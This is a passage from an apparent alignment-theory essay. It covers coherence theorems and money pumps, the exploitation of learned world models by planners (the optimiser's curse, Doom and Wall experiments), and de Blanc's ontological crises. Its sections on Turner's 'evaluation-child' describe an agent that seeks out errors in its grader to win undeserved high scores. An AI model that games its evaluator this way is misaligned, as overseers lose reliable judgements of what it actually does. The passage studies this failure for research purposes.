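In an unpredictable world, the robot could produce many histories, so Shah gives it 1 point at each step for doing whatever its program would do after the history so far. A researcher who had co-published the construction earlier pointed out that this rule needs a correction. Suppose a robot's program switches it off at step 3. Obeying earns 3 points. Disobeying at step 3 and then obeying for ten more steps would earn 2 + 0 + 10 = 12, so switching itself off would not maximise utility. The correction is to award nothing after the first disobedient step, so that disobeying at step 3 earns only 2 points.

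The construction covers only what an agent does. If someone could offer the robot lotteries over complete histories, it might prefer history X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, which would violate transitivity. But only one history happens, so nobody can test this.

Shah thinks people will probably build advanced AI systems that pursue goals. But he argues that this is a prediction about people, which needs evidence about people, and that it doesn't follow from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

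### Ngo's two definitions

Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, looked for a version of Yudkowsky's claim that would not be trivial under Shah's construction. The axioms apply to an agent's preferences at one moment between mutually exclusive outcomes, but the claim about optimised agents is about behaviour observed over time. To apply the axioms to that behaviour, we have to decide what the outcomes are. Ngo tried world-states and world histories.

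If outcomes are world-states, an agent is coherent when a single utility function explains all its choices. The value of a state includes the best that the agent can expect to do from there. Let v(F), v(J) and v(B) be the values, in dollars, of being in San Francisco, San Jose and Berkeley. An agent that pays for all three taxis when it could have stayed put must have

v(J) − 50 ≥ v(F), v(B) − 50 ≥ v(J) and v(F) − 50 ≥ v(B).

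Adding these up gives −150 ≥ 0, so no utility function fits and the agent is incoherent.

If outcomes are histories, the agent may prefer histories in which it travels in a circle. Any series of choices is then coherent, for the reason Shah gives. Since Yudkowsky used the taxi rides as an example of incoherence, Ngo infers that Yudkowsky must have meant outcomes to be something like world-states.

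But no theorem requires an agent to rank world-states instead of histories, and some ordinary ambitions are about histories. Suppose you want to write a book that is read at least once every year for the next thousand years. No single world-state settles whether you succeeded, because the records of earlier years may be lost or forged. In another case, which Shah suggested to Ngo, a musician wants to play a whole song and would not be satisfied to play the last note while falsely believing that they had played the rest. The keeper that minds about three weeks of illness, even though every dog is well tonight, also has a preference about histories.

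The laws of physics may be reversible, in which case the present state of the universe contains its whole past. Ngo answers this objection by saying that ranking states would then have the same problems as ranking histories.

World-states are also too detailed for the taxi argument. A passenger who returns to San Francisco is slightly older and remembers the trip, so they have arrived in a new state, F′, and the third condition should be v(F′) − 50 ≥ v(B). The values v(F) = 0, v(J) = 60, v(B) = 120 and v(F′) = 180 satisfy all three conditions. Similarly, someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later gets an ice cream and a memory of having refused one. The axioms allow an agent to care enormously about that memory, but in ordinary life we ignore such differences and call the person inconsistent.

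Ngo later revised the essay and found further ways for any behaviour to count as coherent. The agent could be indifferent between all states, or it could have imperfect information and strange enough beliefs. He added a note to the original saying he was no longer confident the two definitions were useful, though he still stood by the "broad thrust". The arithmetic of the taxi rides doesn't depend on his definitions being the best ones, since a similar difficulty arises for any choice of outcomes.

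### The individuation dilemma

Whether the circular trip is incoherent depends on how finely we divide up, or "individuate", the outcomes.

| What counts as an outcome | Is the trip incoherent? | What the verdict assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A complete world history | no | nothing |
| A complete world-state | no | nothing |
| Which city the agent is in and how much money it has | yes | the agent doesn't care about anything else |

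If outcomes are described very finely, coherence excludes no behaviour. Coarser descriptions let it exclude some, but only if we assume that the agent is indifferent to whatever they leave out. That is an assumption about what the agent cares about, which we were supposed to learn from coherence. Adding detail to the outcomes can make an apparent mistake disappear, as adding regret did for Allais's lotteries, whereas in Savage's small worlds it could reverse a choice.

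*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* gets a definite result by fixing the outcomes in advance. In its setting, the present state and the agent's action together determine the next state, and only the final state has value. Suppose a keeper who starts in the yard can end the day with the gate open or shut, and chooses open. Starting from the office, it can reach the same two final states, but chooses shut. If the keeper prefers one of these final states to the other, one of its choices was a mistake. The choices conflict only because both starting points lead to the same two final states. If the final state included a record of where the keeper began, there would be four final states and no conflict.

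Broome had raised the problem for human decisions. In his example, Maurice would rather visit Rome than climb in the Alps, because mountains frighten him, and would rather stay home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather climb than stay home, because staying home would be cowardly. These preferences look cyclic. Maurice can reply that staying home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying home after turning down Rome, since only the first is cowardly.

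Maurice's reply is reasonable, but anyone with cyclic preferences could make the same reply. We also couldn't show that Maurice is inconsistent by observing his choices, because nobody can offer him a choice between the two ways of staying at home. Each is defined by the trip he could have taken instead. Broome concluded that the axioms have content only if some preferences are irrational in themselves. Outcomes then count as different if and only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other.

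Gustafsson adopts a similar rule. Someone trying to escape the dean might say that a full professorship with $20 less is a different outcome when you could have had the post for free. Gustafsson replies that if we could distinguish outcomes without restriction, any sequence of choices would be compatible with rationality. He treats two final outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them, and argues that rationality requires indifference in this case.

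This preserves money pumps as arguments about rationality, but it requires a theory of what it is rational to care about. Such a theory is less useful for predicting what a machine will do, because a program's behaviour could depend on the pattern of static on a television screen even though nobody could rationally care about static.

### Outcomes that selection can tell apart

The premise might come from the process that produced the agent. In a reply to Ngo, the researcher Wei Dai proposed grouping world histories together when no optimisation process in our part of the universe is likely to distinguish between them. Suppose the robot twitches in a random sequence R. No such process is likely to distinguish R from another random sequence R′, so the two histories count as the same outcome. A utility function over these outcomes can't give 1 to R and 0 to R′, so Shah's construction fails.

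In a later comment on Shah's essay, Yudkowsky made the related point that most reinforcement learning scores an agent on outcomes. A strategy that goes round in circles scores worse, so training should remove any overwhelming preference for a circular history. He thought the same was true of evolution, and that this is why animals mostly behave as though they had ranked desires.

Both replies make coherence informative by adding facts about selection. Ngo answered Dai that if we argue from such facts, the coherence theorems don't contribute much. Another commenter split Yudkowsky's argument into two claims, that training will make AI systems care about outcomes and that agents which care about outcomes will behave in certain ways. He objected that the first claim often goes unstated. He imagined a classroom stock market in which the pupils don't care about finishing with play money and only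 want the prices to show their favourite funny numbers. The market would be full of easy profits that nobody took. A critic replied that those pupils would soon run out of money and leave the trading to the ones who wanted to win, which is probably right if some pupils do want to win.

Selection also can't easily distinguish the objects of preference that matter here. Training will penalize the keeper for carrying the same bowl back and forth all night, whatever it values. But if the keeper has had no chance to fool its camera, it behaves the same way whether it values dogs or pictures of dogs, so a trainer would give both versions the same grades.

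### Grace's reply

Grace objects that Shah's construction is based only on behaviour. An observer may be able to find a utility function that fits the twitching robot's behaviour, but the robot may have actual preferences and beliefs that conflict with one another. If it does, and it can notice the conflict and change itself, it has a reason to change.

Her example is an assistant program that buys you a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades this to a $7 membership, which adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for going only in the evening. You now pay $6 a week for less than you could have had for $5. The program might have wanted exactly this series of purchases. But if it wants you to have a good membership and to keep your money, and weighs these inconsistently from one comparison to the next, it is wasting $52 a year by its own standards.

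Grace compares couples in two parked cars. The first couple are happy to sit and talk. The second couple are stuck because one of them wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look alike from outside, but we expect the second couple to drive off once they settle their argument.

Grace thinks that removing conflicts will usually leave an agent close to where it began. An agent that trades anything between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on a rate of about twelve, and is unlikely to start wanting something unrelated, such as to ride a dolphin. It will waste less, so it will pursue its goals more forcefully. She admits that nobody knows how strong the pressure towards coherence is. People still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years, and an agent with nothing like preferences inside it may be under no such pressure.

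This is a good answer to the claim that coherence has no effect on behaviour. But it leaves open what the preferences are about, because coherence pressure acts on whatever preferences the agent already has. In Grace's own example, an agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days is not incoherent and has no internal reason to change. Its owner might have a reason to change it, after refusing to trade thirteen blue balls for a red one and finding that the agent had traded fifteen because it was Tuesday. Likewise, a keeper that values pictures of dogs will become more efficient at obtaining those pictures.

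An agent could also reform its preferences without coming close to a single utility function. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* argues that animals and trained neural networks have values that influence their decisions in particular contexts, and that they are poorly described as maximising one fixed utility function over states. A commenter on the essay expects agents to remove conflicts between these values over time, at least where they matter to the agents, but adds that becoming a maximiser in every situation could go against an agent's existing preferences.

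### Does avoiding exploitation require complete preferences?

Arbital's *Coherence theorems* suggests that one might prove a theorem of the form: if we can't view an agent's behaviour as fitting a consistent ranking, the agent must be following a dominated strategy. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that nobody has proved such a theorem for expected utility. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker connect axioms to utility functions and don't mention dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does mention them, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

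Thornley thinks an advanced agent could do without the axiom of Completeness, which rules out what he calls a preferential gap. A gap is easy to confuse with indifference. Suppose you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you are indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg should make you prefer it. If you still have no preference, you have a gap.

The keeper that wants its dogs fed and its kennel quiet has such a gap between "fed and noisy" and "hungry and quiet", which seems to leave it open to a money pump. It starts with fed and noisy and accepts a swap to hungry and quiet, since it doesn't prefer what it had. It then pays a dollar to swap back, since it doesn't prefer hungry and quiet to fed and noisy with a dollar less, and ends up where it started but a dollar poorer.

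But the keeper's preferences allow these swaps without requiring them. Thornley proposes blocking the loss with a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option already turned down. Under this policy, a keeper who has given up fed and noisy refuses to take it back with a dollar less.

The policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided the agent knows which offers are coming, can reason backwards from them and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent gave up A and now has to choose between B and C, and that it prefers B. The policy could force it to take C only if B were worse than A. But C is worse than B, so both options would then be worse than A, and an agent that reasoned backwards would have kept A.

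Shah replied that some theorems of the disputed kind exist. If an agent names a price for every possible swap, and no series of swaps can bring it back to its starting point at a loss, it can't have cyclic preferences. This is true, but an agent with a price for every swap already has complete preferences, and the theorem shows only that those preferences contain no cycles.

Gustafsson's deeper objection is that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach. When the keeper considers the last swap, it can no longer keep fed and noisy for free, and nothing it can still get is better than what it is being offered, so it has no reason to refuse. Thornley grants this for the sake of argument, but points out that the prediction was about what advanced machines will do, and a machine might follow the policy whether or not it has a reason to at that moment. Gustafsson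 also notes that an agent could avoid the pump by completing its preferences. Thornley agrees, but if the policy also avoids the pump, the threat of exploitation doesn't show that agents will complete their preferences.

Other critics asked whether such an agent's preferences gradually become complete anyway, since each refusal rules out more of its later options. Thornley accepts that the agent would act as if they were complete after turning down a wide enough range of things, but this might take a very long time or never happen. One defender of completeness asked for an example of a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences. One reply was that every bounded agent is an example, because working out a preference takes effort. Filling the gaps carefully might take a hundred times as long, and filling them arbitrarily could create cycles that expose the agent to money pumps. This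 reply is more persuasive than an exotic example would be, because even the keeper's everyday goals leave gaps.

Thornley's policy also raises Maurice's problem again. A keeper that follows it will sometimes swap hungry and quiet for fed and noisy with a dollar less, but not if it could previously have kept the dollar. From outside, it behaves as though being fed and noisy with a dollar less were a different outcome when it could have kept the dollar, which is the distinction Gustafsson's rule forbids. The keeper also has to remember what it has turned down. With limited memory it will eventually forget, and it may then accept the losing swap if someone offers it again.

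## Whether a learned model can be exploited

The main objection to preferences over an internal model is that the agent will choose plans that score well only because the model is wrong, which researchers call model exploitation. A keeper can satisfy every axiom while its model is wrong about the dogs. The agent's own search can find a plan that the model overrates, or someone else can supply inputs chosen to mislead the model. The delusion box depends on the agent wanting good footage, but neither of these does, so a keeper that cares only about its dogs can still be wrong about what would help them.

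### The optimiser's curse

An agent that compares plans has only estimates of their value. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest one is usually too high, because a plan is more likely to come top if the error is in its favour. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their example, reproduced in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all truly worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, the highest estimate is 0.85.

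The error grows with the number of plans. If every plan is truly worth 0, the best-looking of 100 plans appears worth about 2.5, and the best-looking of a million appears worth about 4.9.

Real plans differ in value, and the more their true values differ, the smaller the disappointment, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed when they corrected the paper's figures. Suppose the true values also follow a standard normal distribution. The best-looking of 100 plans then appears to be worth about 3.5 and is really worth about 1.8. That is still much better than a plan picked at random, which would be worth 0 on average. With errors like these, a longer search always helps, though by less than it appears to.

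A longer search can do harm if the model makes far larger errors on a few plans than on the rest. Suppose the model is exactly right about ordinary plans, whose values follow a standard normal distribution, but values one plan in 10,000 at 10 when it is really worth −5.

| Plans considered | Average predicted value of the chosen plan | Average real value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
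| 1,000 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 7.7 | −1.7 |
| 100,000 | 10.0 | −5.0 |

Searching further helps until the agent is likely to come across a fault in its model. The predicted value keeps rising after that, so the agent can't tell from its predictions when to stop.

### Experiments inside learned models

The best-known demonstration is by Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, a later version of their *World Models* (2018). They used a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. They trained a neural network on recordings of random play to predict the next frame and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this imitation of the game and tested it in the real game. A temperature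 setting controls how random the imitation is.

| Temperature | Average score in the imitation | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controller survived almost to the end of the imitated game but did slightly worse in the real one than random play, which averages 210. In early experiments, Ha and Schmidhuber saw the controller move in ways that stopped the imitated monsters from ever shooting, or that put out fireballs as they formed. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, describes this as optimising against "the quirks of a neural network".

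Extra randomness made such tricks unreliable. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller scored well above the 750 steps that count as solving the task, but at 1.30 it barely passed that mark. Choosing the temperature by the score in the imitation would have led to the worst setting for the real game.

Newer models have the same problem. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested world models released by other groups. In one task, Wall, an agent must go through a door between two rooms and reach the position shown in a picture. The planner uses the model to predict where 300 sequences of 25 actions would end, keeps the 30 with predicted endings closest to the goal, generates 300 new sequences similar to those, and repeats the process for 30 rounds. Tian and colleagues carried out the planner's current plan after every round on 148 problems.

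The success rate rose to 56 per cent after 11 rounds of search, then fell to 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60. Meanwhile, the model predicted that the plans were ending closer to the goal. The plan after 30 rounds failed on 52 per cent of the problems that the planner had solved in an earlier round.

Tian and colleagues traced the failures to a mistake in the training data. For each unit of action, the agent moves two units in the images but only one in the recorded positions. The model learned both rates and underestimated by half how far an action changes the agent's position. The planner exploited this underestimate by choosing actions that were too large.

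They also checked how reliably the model compared candidate plans. At round 10, 85 per cent of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. By round 20, only 44 per cent did. This drop is consistent with the optimiser's curse, because once the planner has discarded the obviously bad plans, error accounts for more of the remaining differences in predicted cost.

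Tian and colleagues found substantial exploitation in seven of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner they tested. In those seven, the final plan failed on between 14 and 68 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan in the search had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8 per cent, and in two of those it failed on none. Replanning also limits the effect of exploitation. In the benchmark's usual procedure for Wall, the planner stops after 10 rounds and can plan again from wherever the agent ends up, and 88 per cent of attempts had succeeded by the second plan.

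*Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) proposes dividing failures into model error and search error. Model error is the lowest failure rate that any planner could achieve using only the model's scores and the same computing budget, and search error is the rest. Nobody can test every planner, but the failure rate of each one tested puts an upper limit on model error. In the single searches on Wall, stopping after 11 rounds cuts the failure rate from 61 to 44 per cent with the same faulty model. By these definitions, model error accounts for at most 44 of the 61 points and search error for at least 17.

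### How accurate a model has to be

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if the model ranks one policy above another that is actually better. The paper proves that exploitation is unavoidable if the agent can choose from a rich enough set of policies, such as the set of all policies that assign a probability to each action in each state. The only exceptions are when all policies are equally good in the model or in the real world, or when the policies rank in the same order in both.

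The title overstates the theorem, since an inaccurate model that ranks policies correctly is not exploitable. The theorem guarantees only that the model ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. Those two policies might differ very little in value, and the agent might never consider them. But the theorem still holds among policies that are close to the best, so it isn't only about policies nobody would use.

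A second theorem ignores small mistakes. Suppose each step brings a reward between 0 and 1, and the model's probability for what happens next is never off by more than δ. The theorem gives the longest horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead that the agent takes into account, at which no pair of policies can be the wrong way round by more than ε on both sides. It is

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

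If ε is 1, which is the most the agent can earn in one step, this simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ. A model with errors of up to 1 per cent is then safe for 11 steps, and one with errors of up to 0.01 per cent is safe for 101. To plan about ten times as far ahead, the agent needs a model a hundred times as accurate. A keeper planning one day ahead in one-minute steps could tolerate errors of only about one in two million. This is a worst-case guarantee, and less accurate models can work well in practice.

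### Turner's two children

The AI researcher Alex Turner thinks the optimiser's curse is a reason to be careful about what we make agents want. *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, a 2022 essay he wrote with Garrett Baker, describes a mother who wants her son to take school seriously. She could make him care about working hard (Turner calls this boy value-child) or about finding plans that she would evaluate as hard work (evaluation-child).

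Value-child and evaluation-child behave alike at first. But evaluation-child judges plans with a mental model of his mother. She has a crush on the gym teacher, so the model rates plans that keep him near the gym teacher a little too highly. As he gets cleverer, he finds bigger errors in the model to exploit, and eventually his plans have nothing to do with school. Value-child has no reason to look for such errors, because finding them wouldn't help him work hard.

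Turner's argument applies to any agent whose goal is to get a high score from a "grader", meaning anything that evaluates plans. The grader could be a function inside the agent, so the argument doesn't depend on the agent tampering with a device. If the agent can choose from an enormous number of plans, some of them will get undeserved high scores from almost any grader, and an agent that wants the highest score is looking for those plans. In a follow-up, *Don’t align agents to evaluations of plans*, Turner was about 95 per cent confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against agents of this kind. Turner accepts that a grader which approves only a few plans specified in advance can't be exploited, but then the designer already has to know what to do.

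The two goals can lead to the same plan but different responses to a suspected fault in the model. Suppose a fault makes the keeper's model predict perfect health whenever the kennel lights are off. A keeper that wants healthy dogs and a keeper that wants high-scoring plans would both rank switching off the lights first. If they suspected a fault, the keeper that wants healthy dogs would have a reason to investigate, because a better model would help it choose better plans, but the other would not, because its plan already scores highly.

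Value-child can be fooled too. One critic imagined him reading some popular neuroscience, overestimating how much brain surgery could improve his concentration, and asking a friend to operate. Turner agreed that this could happen, but replied that value-child is not searching for such mistakes and would want to avoid them. According to a commenter on the first essay, he might avoid them by thinking about his methods as well as his plans. An agent that does this can predict that grading every possible plan and choosing the highest-scoring one will give it a plan that fools the grader, so it will use another method.

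Wei Dai asked whether an agent that rules out some plans would still be choosing the best-looking of the rest. Turner answered that people seldom consider more than about three plans, and that most of the effort goes into coming up with them. This did not reassure Dai, because people still fall for cults and crazy ideologies. Dai added that an AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as the society does, and so encounter as many dangerous ideas. Turner thought most cases of people falling for such ideas involve others who spread them to win followers, while Dai thought many come from people sincerely trying to answer hard questions.

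Rohin Shah objected that considering only two or three plans is not safe in itself, because the risk also depends on where the plans came from. If the keeper chooses between two plans that a subroutine has picked out of a million by their scores, the curse applies to the million. Shah added that an attempt to give an agent good values can also fail. His example was an "almost-value-child" who values challenges that require hard work, so he enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect to produce good results, whereas one badly overrated plan can ruin a search for the highest score. Shah replied that a grader doesn't have to be perfect either, as long as the agent can't exploit the grader's errors.

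Turner is right that wanting healthy dogs is different from wanting plans that score well. But with the same faulty model, a keeper that wants healthy dogs will pick the same bad plan as one that wants high scores, if it searches just as hard and doesn't check the model. Wanting healthy dogs protects them only if it leads the keeper to search differently or to check its model.

### When someone else chooses the inputs

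A coherent agent can also lose to someone who knows more. Suppose the food lorry is late on 80 per cent of days, but the keeper puts the chance at 50 per cent. A neighbour who knows the true figure offers a daily bet in which the keeper pays $1 if the lorry is late and receives $1.10 if it is on time. The keeper expects to gain 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.05 a day, but loses 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1.10 = $0.58 a day on average. If the days are independent, the chance that the keeper is ahead after 100 days is less than one in a million.

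This isn't a money pump, because the keeper wins whenever the lorry is on time. Coherence rules out sets of bets that lose money whatever happens, but it doesn't make the agent's probabilities match the world.

A coherent keeper may or may not learn from its losses, depending on the beliefs it started with. If it began by treating every rate of lateness as equally likely, after 8 late days out of 10 it would put the chance of another late day at 9/12, or 75 per cent, and stop betting. If it began certain that each day was like the toss of a fair coin, it would still put the chance at 50 per cent after a thousand days.

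The offer of a bet is also evidence. Suppose the keeper thinks that half the people who offer such bets know whether the lorry will be late and always back the right side, while the other half pick a side at random. When someone bets that the lorry will be late, the keeper should raise its probability of that from 50 to 75 per cent and refuse the bet. But this reasoning protects the keeper only if its estimate of how much other people know is roughly right.

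An opponent can also mislead an agent through its own behaviour. MIT Technology Review describes experiments in which the researcher Adam Gleave and colleagues trained simulated stick figures to play two-player games such as sumo wrestling and kicking a ball at a goal, then trained a second set of players to exploit the first. Gleave said in a 2020 interview on the podcast AXRP that this took less than 24 hours on a desktop computer and that the second set won in a "really surprising way". The players did not plan with an explicit world model, so the experiments are indirect evidence about whether such a model can be exploited. The attackers could also practise against a fixed victim, which is not always possible outside a laboratory.

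Even if an agent limits its own search, someone else can search for inputs that its model misjudges. A keeper that considers three plans a night is unlikely to find a rare fault in its model. But a dishonest dog-food seller with a copy of the model could try a million doctored photographs and send the keeper only the one that produced the highest health score. Turner concedes that value-child would similarly be fooled if someone who wanted him to be lazy controlled what he saw.

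### What the remedies assume

Tian and colleagues tried several remedies on Wall without allowing any replanning.

| Change to the method | Final plans that succeed on Wall |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Keep actions within the range of the training data | 52% |
| Stop the search early | 56% |
| Penalise plans on which five models disagree | 61% |
| Check each plan against its own predicted states | 76% |
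| Correct the training data and retrain the model | 82% |

The standard statistical treatment of the optimiser's curse is to pull high estimates back towards what one expected beforehand. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post, notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and another published a year later both use this Bayesian approach. In the earlier example where true values and errors vary equally, the agent should halve every estimate. It would then correctly expect its chosen plan to be worth 1.8 instead of 3.5. But this leaves the order of the estimates unchanged, so the agent still chooses the same plan. To choose differently, it has to know which estimates are less reliable. For example, an agent that knew ordinary plans are almost never worth 10 could dismiss any plan that seemed to be.

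Penalising uncertainty works only if the model is uncertain where it is wrong. Tian and colleagues tested whether they could detect plans that had gone wrong by measuring the distance from each plan's predicted ending to the nearest training example. On a scale where 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is guessing, this measure scored 0.47 on Wall and 0.46 on a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. The planner had selected every plan because its predicted ending looked realistic, so the failures looked as familiar as the successes. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on autonomous driving, points out that a planner that avoids unfamiliar situations also misses any improvements to be found there.

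Using several models helps most if they make different mistakes. Suppose five models each have a 1 per cent chance of overrating a bad plan. All five will overrate it once in ten billion times if their errors are independent, but once in a hundred times if the errors all come from the same mistake in the training data. The wrong position labels in Wall could easily mislead every model trained on them, which may be why penalising disagreement recovered only part of the loss.

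Apart from correcting the data, the most effective check that Tian and colleagues tried uses a small extra network. For each block of five actions, this network estimates the sum of the actions from the predicted states before and after. The planner then penalises plans whose actions don't add up to that estimate. In Wall, this exposes plans whose actions are too large for the movement that the model predicts. The check assumes that the total action can be inferred from the two successive states. It raised the success rate of all seven planners that had lost many problems, but it brought no significant gain for the other six and sometimes seemed to lower their success rate, in one case from 67 to 52 per cent.

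The agent can also collect new information where its plans fail. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a planner for a robot arm exploited a model that predicted a cube would stick to the arm even when the grasp missed. The researchers ran the planner, recorded the results, retrained the model on them and then retrained the planner. On the harder problems, the success rate rose from 83.4 to 88.6 per cent with one model and from 66.6 to 84.8 per cent with another. The paper does not establish when the exploitation will return. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent that writes its model as a computer program. When a prediction fails, the agent stops its plan and repairs the program, using the failure as a counterexample.

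This remedy works only if the agent can detect its failures and tolerate their consequences. Hidden kidney disease might never show up as a failed prediction, however often the keeper checks its camera. A self-driving car can crash while exploring unfamiliar situations, so *SAFER* stages failures offline and has an expert annotate them.

Limiting the search assumes that good plans are easier to find than overrated ones, and that the agent knows when to stop. Early stopping on Wall reached only 56 per cent, even when the best round to stop at was chosen with hindsight. A commenter on Turner's first essay suggested another rule, softmax, which chooses at random but favours higher scores. Dai objected that softmax makes almost the same choice as taking the maximum when one option scores far above the others. Suppose an agent picks each plan with a probability proportional to e raised to the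 power of its score. If it considers 10,000 plans and one of them hits the fault, it will pick that plan about 57 per cent of the time, whereas an agent that takes the maximum will always pick it. But the ordinary plans it picks are worth only about 1 on average, while the best ordinary plan is worth about 3.9.

### Whether world-state preferences escape the objection

An agent that ranks world-states also needs a model to work out which state each plan will lead to. If the model predicts that switching off the lights will make the dogs healthy, a keeper that ranks complete worlds will switch them off, just like one that ranks its model's health variable. So will a keeper that ranks propositions, because its probability that the dogs will be healthy comes from the same beliefs.

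Any agent that plans with a faulty model can make mistakes, even if its preferences are about its inputs. In Ha and Schmidhuber's experiment, the controller's goal was to survive for as many steps as possible, and at low temperatures the learned model was badly wrong about how long it would survive. But what an agent prefers affects how easily it can discover a mistake. An agent that cares about its inputs will soon learn whether it got the ones it expected, while a keeper that cares about kidneys may never find out that its plan failed.

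The internal-model view has a special problem only if the keeper ranks plans by the health scores its model predicts. An overrated plan then gives the keeper what it wants, so there is no mistake to correct. On Wentworth's version, the overrated plan is a mistake by the keeper's own standard, so that version is no more open to exploitation than a ranking of world-states.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that whenever a faulty model reverses the ranking of two policies, some wrong reward function would also reverse their ranking in the real world. So someone who sees the keeper choose the worse policy can't tell from that choice alone whether the keeper is mistaken about the dogs or wants something else.

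## What happens to preferences when the model changes

If an agent replaces a faulty model with a better one, the new model may lack the variables that the agent's preferences were about. Suppose the keeper's model puts each dog in one of two hidden states, well (utility 1) or ill (utility 0). After retraining, the model represents each dog by forty measurements of its blood and organs. It predicts much more accurately, but none of its variables is "well" or "ill", so the utility function has no input.

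An agent faces an ontological crisis when its model changes and its goal refers to things the new model doesn't clearly define. The term comes from de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), and an agent's ontology is the collection of things in its model. De Blanc imagines an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In classical physics, temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the designer can define the goal in terms of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither clearly defined nor fundamental, it has no obvious way to tell how good a state is, and it can't plan until it finds one.

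An agent that never changed its model would avoid the crisis, but de Blanc thought it would not be very powerful. An agent that ranks its inputs, as AIXI does, would also avoid the crisis, because the set of possible inputs stays the same whatever the agent learns. De Blanc rejected this option too, because the agent may manipulate its inputs.

### Carrying a utility function into a new model

De Blanc's procedure applies to models with finitely many hidden states. When the agent takes an action x, the model moves to a new state, which produces an input. The table Tˣ gives the probability of each new state given the previous one, and the table A gives the probability of each input in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

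The aim is to find a map φ that gives each new state a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state s is then an average of old utilities:

U₁(s) = Σ φ(o | s)·U₀(o), summed over the old states o.

To choose φ, de Blanc adds a map in the opposite direction, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. The two maps should let either model stand in for the other:

- φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ. If you translate a new state into the old model, act there and translate the result back, you should get the new model's prediction.
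- φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀ˣ, for the same reason in reverse.
- A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀, so that translated states predict the same inputs.

A program adjusts both maps to minimise the total Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

In de Blanc's example, an agent thinks it is in a corridor four squares long and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran the program ten times from random starting values, and the table shows the best result. The last column shows the same map applied to a different goal, standing on old square 3.

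| New square | Old square it counts as | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The translation preserves the goal of reaching the second square from the right, but not the goal of reaching the third square from the left. In the short corridor these were the same square, but in the longer one they are squares 4 and 3. The translation favours square 4, so an agent that wanted the third square from the left would go to the wrong place.

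The match between the two models is also inexact in the middle. An agent that steps right from square 3 in the new model arrives at square 4. If we instead translate square 3 into the old model, step right there and translate back, square 4 has a probability of only 36 per cent, and the right-hand end has 50 per cent.

### Several answers, or none

De Blanc's program found several local optima, which are pairs of maps that no small change improves, so different runs can give the agent different utilities. Two maps can also fit equally well. Suppose the keeper's model includes a distant dog that is either happy or unhappy, and the keeper can neither observe it nor affect it. De Blanc requires the map to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the states' names. Mapping "happy" to "happy" and mapping "happy" to "unhappy" then both give a perfect match, even if the new model is identical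 to the old one, and the second map reverses the keeper's preference.

The procedure can't choose between maps if the new model allows an input that was impossible under the old one, because the divergence is then infinite for every φ. It also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and possible actions. De Blanc described it as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and hoped that others would find something better.

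Even a clear answer may not be what the agent wanted. Suppose the keeper's new model keeps "well" and "ill" and adds a third state, "medicated", for a dog with kidney disease that a drug keeps comfortable. Under the best map, this state corresponds to "well" with probability 0.7 and "ill" with probability 0.3, so the state's utility is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

The figure of 0.7 reflects how closely medicated dogs resemble healthy ones in what the keeper sees and in how they respond to its actions. With a sharper camera, the same keeper might have arrived at 0.4. The figure is not a judgement about how good a medicated life is, or the chance that a medicated dog is really well. The keeper may already know everything about the drug and the kidneys, in which case no observation could settle whether the dog is really well.

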